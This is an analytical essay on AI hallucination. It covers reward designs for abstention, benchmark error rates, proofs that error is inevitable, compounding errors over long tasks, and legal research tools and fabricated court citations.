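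The system answered 89.1% of questions correctly, compared with 89.5% for ordinary retrieval without the oracle, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. The oracle's claimed advantage is that it gave no false answers and never abstained wrongly. That perfect score follows almost entirely from the definition of an appropriate abstention, because abstaining counted as appropriate when the claim was not in the database, and the oracle abstains when a claim is missing.

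The experiment also assumed that the second program extracts every claim perfectly, which no such program does. About 15% of the attributes in the database came from a language model, so the oracle could certify a hallucination as fact. The oracle caught only half of the claims that broke its rules. The researchers ran each condition once.

Their test of learned abstention is even weaker. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on examples in which "I don't know" replaced its wrong answers. Only 56.7% of its abstentions were appropriate, which they call barely better than chance, but that comparison holds only if half the questions called for abstention. The model scored 16.7% before training and 8.6% after, both below the 20% they give for random guessing, so something besides a lack of knowledge may have gone wrong. The main problem is that the model was trained to imitate examples,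 with no penalty for errors, which is the remedy the experiment is supposed to refute.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can put such a penalty into training. In a common version, the model writes several answers to a question and a program scores each one. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. The objective is now to maximize the average score, and fluency does not raise a wrong answer's score.

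Whether a model learns to admit ignorance depends partly on how the reward scores abstention. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two answers, one that admits ignorance and one that invents a fact. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, both score −1 and training does not favor the admission. In the experiments, this reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero. When abstaining earned 0 instead, the admission scored higher than the invention, and the model continued to abstain on some questions.

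A reward of 0 for abstaining sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which is far too low for medicine. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user picks a threshold t and abstaining earns 2t − 1, or 0.8 for a threshold of 90%. A guess with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is the better choice whenever p is below t. The method makes the open rubric part of the training objective. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

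This training can also collapse. If the model abstains in every response in a group, all the responses earn the same reward, and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses such failures and presents them as a caveat to the programme of Kalai and colleagues. Damani and colleagues offer an alternative, close to the repair proposed in that paper, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. Their method rewards correct answers and penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question gets the smallest average penalty by stating 70%. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would go further and make estimating what is true the main purpose of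 training.

All these methods need a way to grade the answers. No program can determine whether a patient should have vancomycin at all, or whether a legal memo gives the right weight to an awkward precedent, so for such questions developers depend on human raters or other language models. Even in mathematics, according to Kalai and colleagues, language models used as graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions.

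Medicine does produce its own signal, since a blood test shows what a dose did. But the result arrives later, for one patient at a time, and nobody can give the same patient eight different doses to see which ones score above average. Developers can train on past records instead, but each record shows only the effect of the dose the patient received.

Rewards also can't teach a model a fact it has no way of finding. If a birthday is missing from the training data, the best thing the model can learn is to abstain. It is an open question how far abstention learned on trivia and mathematics carries over to advice about patients. *KARL* (2026) describes the balance between reducing hallucinations and keeping the model useful as still underexplored, even on questions with known answers.

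### Error rates in late 2026

Current models hallucinate much less than those of a year ago, though the size of the improvement depends on what the wrong answers are divided by. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark updated in October 2026, asks models to recall facts in fields including law, health, business and software. Its accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Its net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. What it calls the hallucination rate is

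wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. It excludes questions the model got right, so it is not the chance that a given answer is wrong.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The other figures in the table are approximations calculated from these. The third row leaves out partial answers.

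| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, of all questions | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 5% | 22% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 7% | 24% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |

Fable ranks first by accuracy, although about a quarter of its answers are wrong. A person who acts on the answers without checking them would do better with Carbon, which leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly and left about half or more without a full answer.

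When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero. By April 2026 the top score was 33, according to an earlier edition of the company's results. The current top score of 54 is on a harder set of questions, because the company has since removed those that had become too easy. Gains of this size are hard to reconcile with the claim that training cannot narrow the gap between plausibility and truth. The scores do not show how much of the gain came from better abstention and how much from knowing more facts.

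Progress is also uneven. In a September 2026 system card (a document that describes a model's tests and risks), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without access to sources. The newer model gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Harder questions still produce many errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for the earlier Mythos Preview, describes a 12-language test of facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1% of all questions and unsure on 55.2%. If it answered the rest correctly, about 27% of its definite answers were wrong.

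### Whether a different core would escape

Even if later training had failed completely, that would not show that reliable AI needs a new core, because the limit for facts that appear once holds for any algorithm that learns from examples, whatever its architecture. An energy-based model that learned from the same text and stayed calibrated would be wrong about the same unseen birthdays. It could avoid these errors by abstaining or looking the birthdays up, but a language model can do both too.

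The case for a new core is stronger when the core learns from something other than text. The vancomycin software doesn't have this kind of gap between plausibility and truth, because its developers fitted it to drug concentrations in patients' blood. It still makes errors, but those come from its equations and from variation between patients. This advantage comes from the data and the objective, and it exists only where someone has measured the relevant quantity. No comparable measurements exist for most of the questions doctors and lawyers ask.

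Even the structural critics do not propose removing the transformer. Ackermann and Emanuilov would keep it to handle language and have a separate program decide which claims reach the user. This is a form of scaffolding, and it works only as well as its database and the program that extracts the claims.

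## Proofs that error is inevitable and the argument that errors accumulate

The lower bound of Kalai and colleagues applies to models with calibrated probabilities, and a model can avoid it by abstaining. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims to prove a stronger result, that nobody can eliminate hallucination from language models. Its argument uses computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

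### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues imagine a world in which every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function f. They treat a language model as any program that takes in a string of text, always finishes, and returns another string. Such a model hallucinates if it still gets at least one question wrong no matter how many examples of f it has trained on. This definition covers much more than confident falsehoods or unsupported claims, since a single arithmetic error is enough.

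The proof constructs an f that defeats every model on a list. Suppose three models answer three questions with whole numbers:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **2** | 1 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **9** |
| Correct answer, f | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Each number in the bottom row is one more than the diagonal number in its column. Model 1 is therefore wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2 and model 3 about question 3. Model 3 is right about question 1, but the proof requires only one error from each model.

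The table can be infinite, with a column for every possible question and a row for every model after every stage of its training. One such table can include all current language models, because their computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A program can generate the list of models, so a program can also compute f and answer every question correctly, although no model in the table can.

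A small change to the argument gives each model infinitely many errors instead of just one. Let the correct answer to question n be one more than the largest answer that models 1 through n give to it. The bottom row becomes 5, 8 and 10. Model 1 is now wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onwards, and model 3 about every question from the third. The argument also works on a single model if the rows are its stages of training.

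This proof does not depend on transformers or on predicting text. The vancomycin software, a world model or an energy-based model could each fill a row, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one learned foundation over another.

The theorem also reveals little about how models handle the questions people actually ask, because the proof defines the correct answers to contradict the models. A program that correctly adds two numbers would be wrong every time if the "correct" answer were defined as the sum plus one. Xu and colleagues also name some more natural problems that existing models cannot solve. One is listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps. For n = 50, the list has more than a quadrillion entries, so ordinary software would not finish it in a reasonable time either.

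Xu and colleagues exempt systems with outside knowledge, programmed guardrails or human control, because such systems have information about f beyond the training examples. This exemption seems too broad for tools, since a language model joined to a calculator and a fixed database is still one program and so belongs in the table too. It avoids the error only if the outside source is right about whichever f applies.

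Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, claim to prove that retrieval lets a model escape inevitable error. They represent retrieval as an oracle and define the correct answer as whatever the oracle returns, so a model that copies the oracle cannot be wrong. But real databases have gaps and errors. They also extend the diagonal argument to models that choose their answers at random, but this guarantees only that the chance of error is at least one divided by the number of possible answers, which is small when there are many.

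### Infinitely many errors with a tiny probability

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that knows only the first 20 answers is wrong about infinitely many questions, but those make up less than one in a million of the questions users ask.

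Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, build their reply on this point. They accept the diagonal argument and prove that developers can nevertheless make the probability of hallucination as small as they like, under these conditions:

- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
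- There is enough training data.
- To know in advance how much is enough, developers also need a limit on how often long questions occur.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns a blank for anything else. This program needs an enormous amount of data, since 26 letters and a space can form about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of just 20 characters. They also prove that any other method would need exponentially more data as questions get longer, unless it exploits some regularity in language. They use the memoriser only to show that when real models hallucinate too often, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit established by the diagonal argument.

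The reply succeeds at that, but it does not show that any affordable model will reach a low error rate. A hospital could not meet the conditions exactly, because medical records contain mistakes and new drugs change what doctors ask. Even a small probability of error may be too large when the harm is severe. Suzuki and colleagues note that information theory routinely ignores errors whose probability can be made arbitrarily small, but they concede that other fields may not be able to ignore them.

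### What a system can answer without ever being wrong

In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many yes-or-no questions a system can answer if it may abstain but must never be wrong. The system always finishes and replies "yes", "no" or "abstain".

A formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication can prove some statements and refute others, but it leaves the rest undecided. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on every undecided statement.

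It is difficult to determine when a program should give up. A program can search for a proof and a refutation of a statement at the same time, and it will eventually find one if either exists. If the statement is undecided, the program will run forever. A time limit prevents this but also makes the program abstain on provable statements whose proofs take too long to find.

Imamura's result covers neural, symbolic and hybrid systems. It does not apply to simpler theories such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, because an algorithm can determine whether any statement in them is true.

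The theorem also does not limit the percentage of real cases that a system can answer correctly. Coverage here means a set of questions, and any finite set can be covered in principle, because a lookup table of correct answers is a program. All the questions that doctors will ask in the next century form a finite set, so neither Imamura's theorem nor that of Xu and colleagues rules out a system that answers them all correctly, though finding the correct answers is hard.

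### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for an obstacle inside the model, where many components contribute to each answer. He wants four things from the process that combines them:

- It reports the components' knowledge truthfully.
- It shows no more confidence than the components supplied.
- Every relevant component takes part.
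- The answer is the best that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves in three mathematical settings that these properties can conflict. The first treats the components as bidders in an auction and uses a theorem from economics. It assumes that the components hold independent private knowledge and compete over a fact they share. In the second, the components give probabilities for the next token, and the properties conflict only if the components disagree about the token that actually comes next.

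The second proof relies on Jensen's inequality. Suppose one component of a model gives the next token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Under the −log p penalty used in training, their penalties are 0.11 and 0.69, which average 0.40. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gets 0.7, for which the penalty is only 0.36. This difference of 0.04 is the sort of imbalance that the theorem concerns, but it arises here without the model producing a false statement.

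In the third setting, a simplified transformer, the imbalance always appears, but its size depends on how the analyst divides the network into components. Karpowicz acknowledges that a different division changes the imbalance without changing the model's output. He also states that the theorems concern excess confidence, not factual error, and that they do not imply failure for every model or every question. He has not tested the theory on real models.

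Karpowicz's own example weakens the claim in his title. A user asks about the outcome of trade negotiations, and the model knows that they took place but not how they ended. It could invent an agreement, or report that the negotiations took place and say it doesn't know the outcome. Karpowicz counts the second reply as truthful and says it uses the available knowledge. He objects that the user may find it unsatisfying, but a doctor asking about a drug would usually want that kind of reply.

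### A small chance of error at every step

Yann LeCun's case against language models includes a simpler argument, which he presented at a debate in March 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it. If each step goes wrong with probability e, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

(1 − e)ⁿ

However small e is, this falls towards zero as n grows. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that an error at any step ruins the result, and that the system never recovers from one.

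The last assumption greatly affects the result. If the system catches and corrects a share c of its errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. The table gives the results for steps that are 99.9% accurate.

| Steps | No recovery | 99% of slips corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |

Even without recovery, the formula does not show that long tasks are out of reach. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around and ask how many steps a model can complete with a given chance of success s. If each step is right with probability p, the answer is

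ln s ÷ ln p

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, ten times as long.

The formula applies equally to language models, to a nurse working through a checklist, and to a new kind of AI system that makes one decision after another. LeCun therefore also has to claim that language models cannot reduce their errors or recover from them as well as other systems can.

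### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant as a task gets longer. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

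Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet for the best Qwen or Gemma model tested, which has 32 billion parameters, the chance of a perfect record fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, that would have taken 69 turns.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the history that the models saw. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell as the researchers added more wrong totals, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model updated the total correctly. Errors made further errors more likely, so the simple formula, which assumes that errors are independent, was too optimistic. The researchers found the same effect in more realistic tests of agents.

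Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning made them less likely to continue the pattern of earlier answers, or because the system removes their earlier reasoning from the history. Removing the whole history also helped the other models, whereas asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

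Models could also complete much longer tasks when they reasoned in writing first. The researchers measured the most words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3 could not reach four words, while its reasoning counterpart R1 processed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

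Other work on repetitive tasks has also found that errors do not follow the simple formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an accuracy "cliff", typically at lengths between 10 and 300, far below the amount of text the models can take in. It attributes the cliff to errors spreading from one position to others through the attention mechanism, by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula, which has two adjustable numbers, closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions. They also found ways to write prompts that reduce errors.

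### When only some tokens matter

The assumption that every step matters equally is plainly wrong for ordinary prose. In a note about vancomycin, a clumsy phrase does no harm, but a wrong unit can change the dose a thousandfold. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens and the rest, with separate error rates:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

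They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. A text of 1,000 tokens would then have about 90 of these key tokens. If each key token has a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are never wrong, the chance that the whole text is correct is about 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, it would be about 0.004%.

That is a large improvement, but the chance of success still falls exponentially if the share of key tokens stays at 9%. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or eventually stops growing. They support the idea with results from several lines of research but concede that nobody has measured all the quantities in the formula together on one benchmark, so it remains a plausible hypothesis. A long patient history can add new facts on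 every page, so the number of key decisions may not level off.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much error correction can achieve. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

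The researchers' system, MAKER, splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call gives a language model only the information needed for one move, and the model returns that move and the new position. A model therefore doesn't have to work through a long history containing its own errors.

The system asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards replies with warning signs such as a faulty format, since a model that gets the format wrong may also have got the move wrong. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

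pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99%, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is practically zero. With a lead of three votes, the chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle without an error is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. These figures assume that the votes are independent, which is often untrue when models share weaknesses.

MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models that do not reason at length before answering. This is strong evidence against the claim that autoregressive models are bound to fail at long tasks. It is also a success for scaffolding, because the reliability came from the surrounding program. Taking a majority vote only on final answers is less effective. In Sinha and colleagues' adding task, it increased the feasible task length only slightly.

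Voting works only if no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the chance of choosing correctly to about 16%. This could happen in medicine, because the models that applied familiar drug warnings to patients who were exceptions often made the same kind of mistake. Voting could make such a mistake more likely.

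### Why medicine and law may differ

The researchers who built MAKER defined the steps in advance, and they leave open how a system could find a good way to divide up other tasks. In the puzzle, the position of the disks provides all the information needed to choose the next move. But a patient's record may omit the kidney disease that should change the dose, and more votes would not supply that missing fact. Similarly, a lawyer's next step may depend on a document the other side has not yet filed.

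The puzzle also has one correct move at each step, so a program can count identical answers. This is harder with legal arguments, because two good ones may share hardly a sentence. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make errors.

They acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but defend the puzzle as a test of whether language models can work through many steps. In practice, an engineer would use the conventional program, just as a hospital would use a calculator to estimate clearance.

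Many clinical requests are too short for accumulated error to be the main danger. A dose calculation, for example, may take only five steps: reading the patient's age, weight and creatinine, estimating clearance, and calculating the dose. If each step is 99.9% accurate, all five will be correct 99.5% of the time. A single step that the model usually gets wrong, such as recognising that a warning does not apply, would do far more damage.

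When a system acts in the world, an error may also come to light only after it has had an effect. MAKER can discard a bad vote before moving a disk, but a blood test can reveal that a vancomycin dose was too high only after the patient has received it. The doctor can then lower the next dose.

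## Retrieval and cited sources, with law as the test

Law is a good field in which to try retrieval because a lawyer can look up every case in a brief before filing it. Courts publish their decisions, and commercial databases collect them.

Without retrieval, a model has no information about changes in the law after its training data ends. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes an administrative law exam on which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. The Supreme Court had overruled it in June 2024, but o3's training data ended in May 2024.

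### One question, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court adopted that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which barred states from placing an undue burden on abortion before the fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, so the right answer is that the standard no longer applies under the federal Constitution. Courts now apply rational basis review, meaning they uphold a law if it has a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tried this question, or one much like it, on two commercial research tools, and both got it wrong.

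The system first turns the request into a search query, and it may search for the wrong issue. One bar exam question that Magesh and colleagues used asked whether a court should dismiss a suit over a plane crash. The question was about negligence, but Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The abortion question poses a different risk because it is worded as if the standard still applies, and a query built from those words will favour cases that apply it.

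Next comes the search. Many systems convert the query and every stored passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between a query q and a document d is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The formula doesn't account for whether a passage is still law. For the abortion question, three decades of opinions discuss undue burdens as current law, so a search by resemblance will find plenty of them. Resemblance can mislead in other ways too. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it produced a real case, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short order used the word "judge" nine times.

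The system can pass only a limited number of passages to the model, so it ranks what it has found. If it ranks by wording alone, it may select a case from the wrong court, state or decade. Legal publishers partly address this with citators, indexes that flag cases later courts have overruled. A citator would flag *Casey*. But Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* and relied on that opinion's description of *Casey*. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court had overturned, and the citator had marked it as positive.

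When the model reads the passages, it may mistake one side's argument for the court's decision or miss the sentence that matters. Ask Practical Law AI answered that the undue burden standard applies before viability, citing three articles. All three discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one mentions *Roe*'s overturning in its title. The product shows which documents it retrieved but not which excerpts it used, so it is unclear whether the model received those parts.

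When writing the answer, the model can add a claim that appears in none of the passages. For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The model may also rely on its training instead of the documents, and it has probably seen far more text written under *Casey* than under *Dobbs*.

Finally, the system attaches citations, which may not support the sentences they follow or may be missing where a reader most needs them. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first, then added citations and left out any that the citator had flagged. If so, readers saw the mistaken rule without the flag that would have warned them about it.

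### True answers with the wrong support

An answer can be false, or it can be true but cite a source that does not support it. Magesh and colleagues grade these two errors separately, and use the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage as an example.

| Answer | Grade |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Hallucination |
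| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| No | Hallucination |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |

A lawyer who copied the *Miranda* citation into a brief would mislead the court even though she was right about the law.

Vendors have used narrower definitions of hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. By that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would never hallucinate. Computer scientists often call an answer grounded if it matches the retrieved documents, regardless of what those documents are. Magesh and colleagues also require the documents to apply to the question, so they count an accurate summary of a case from the wrong state as a failure.

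### The tools of 2024

The researchers registered their 202 questions before the main test, so they could not choose questions to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They ran the questions between March and May 2024 and graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, marked a sample of 48 answers and gave the same grade to 85% of them.

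| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4, working without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX.

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it gave so few complete answers. Hallucinations make up about 46% of its complete answers, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, which could not cover every question. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to include an error.

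The researchers also compared the hallucinated answers with the documents the tools had retrieved to judge what had contributed to each error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. Westlaw's search often found useful documents that the model then misread, so a better search engine would have prevented only some of its errors. The researchers were outsiders and made these judgments without being able to inspect the systems.

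LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts that both vendors disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, but it did not publish those tests. It had also refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times, and granted it only after they released their first results. LexisNexis said it promised real links but not perfection.

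A stronger objection is that the questions were harder than a lawyer's usual work. The researchers made them hard on purpose, and they state that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in ordinary use. They tested vendors' claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations and showed that it was false. Both companies have since released new products, so the exact rates are now mainly of historical interest.

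### Students and lawyers as the comparison

Lawyers can correct a tool's mistakes before anyone else sees them, so what they produce with its help also matters. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested this in a randomised trial with law students. Each of the 127 students did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of Michigan's law school. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources. The o1-preview model reasons at length before answering but had no retrieval.

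Both tools improved the quality of the work. They also raised productivity in five of the six assignments, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. LawNext (2025), a legal technology site, reports from the preprint that the graders found 3 hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students using no AI.

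That is encouraging for retrieval, but the comparison rests on only 14 hallucinations. If each had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The tools also differed in ways other than retrieval, and o1-preview deepened the legal analysis more. Schwarcz and colleagues expect combining the two approaches to work best, and newer products already do so. OpenAI and vLex, which owns Vincent AI, gave the students free access but did not fund the trial.

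Vals AI's *VLAIR* compares AI products with lawyers. In July 2025 the company gave 200 research questions from US law firms to ChatGPT and three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). It later discarded one faulty question. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions using any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the citations for 40% and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%.

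The lawyers may have been better than their score suggested. They wrote shorter answers, which could lose marks for leaving out parts of the reference answer, and they received fewer zeros than the AI products. They also did better than the products on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the work required context and judgment.

ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products, but their citations scored 6 points higher. Because ChatGPT searched the web, the test compared two kinds of retrieval. The legal databases seem to have improved the sources more than the answers. The scores include partial credit, so 80% accuracy does not mean that one answer in five was wrong.

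Vals AI told the products which jurisdiction to search, which removed one common source of error. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores averaged 14 points lower. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI. Neither the Vals AI report nor the student trial shows how much Lexis and Westlaw have improved since 2024.

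### Fabricated citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists this and other decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material AI had invented.

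Charlotin's list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a legal AI vendor. The list therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown by about five a day since. Most of the cases involve fake citations, but the list also covers false quotations, misdescribed cases and other invented material.

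We can't tell from the count how often AI tools invent citations, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with them. If the number of such filings tripled while the error rate halved, the count would still rise by half. Each decision also counts as one case, however many errors it involved. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, for example, a federal appeals court sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog.

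The list also omits errors that no court noticed. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. eDiscovery Today doubts this, arguing that better detection should also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But courts rarely recheck briefs in closed cases, so most errors they missed at the time would stay off the list. A fake case is also easier to catch than a real one that does not support the argument, because a search for the fake case finds nothing. And the list includes people without lawyers who used general chatbots, so the total is weak evidence about products built for law firms.

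### Whether a citation check is enough

A critic of language models can object that retrieval does not fix the underlying defect, because the model still produces plausible text, only with better documents to draw on. The errors found in the Stanford study partly support this objection. Westlaw's tool several times reported the opposite of what a court had decided, even though it had access to the case.

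The reply is that lawyers mainly need traceable sources that they can check before relying on them. Warren (2025) argues in *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings*, published on Thomson Reuters's website, that better lawyering is the cure. The company has an interest in this view because it sells research tools, but courts also hold lawyers responsible. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida changed its court rules to require that filings include a verification that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately.

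Some of this checking needs no judgment. A program can check whether a case exists and whether a quotation appears in it, and a citator can show whether a later court has overruled the case. Looking up the case names would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata*.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) involved a subtler failure. A lawyer had prepared an appeal brief with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, recounts that the judges became suspicious when they saw that the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The authorities in his briefs were real. But three quotations did not appear in the sources he cited, and the briefs misrepresented two of the court's earlier rulings, according to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. A text search would have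 found the false quotations in seconds, but someone had to read the two rulings to see that the briefs misrepresented them. The lawyer apparently used the tool after August 2025, so newer legal products can still lead to such errors, though one case cannot show how often they do.

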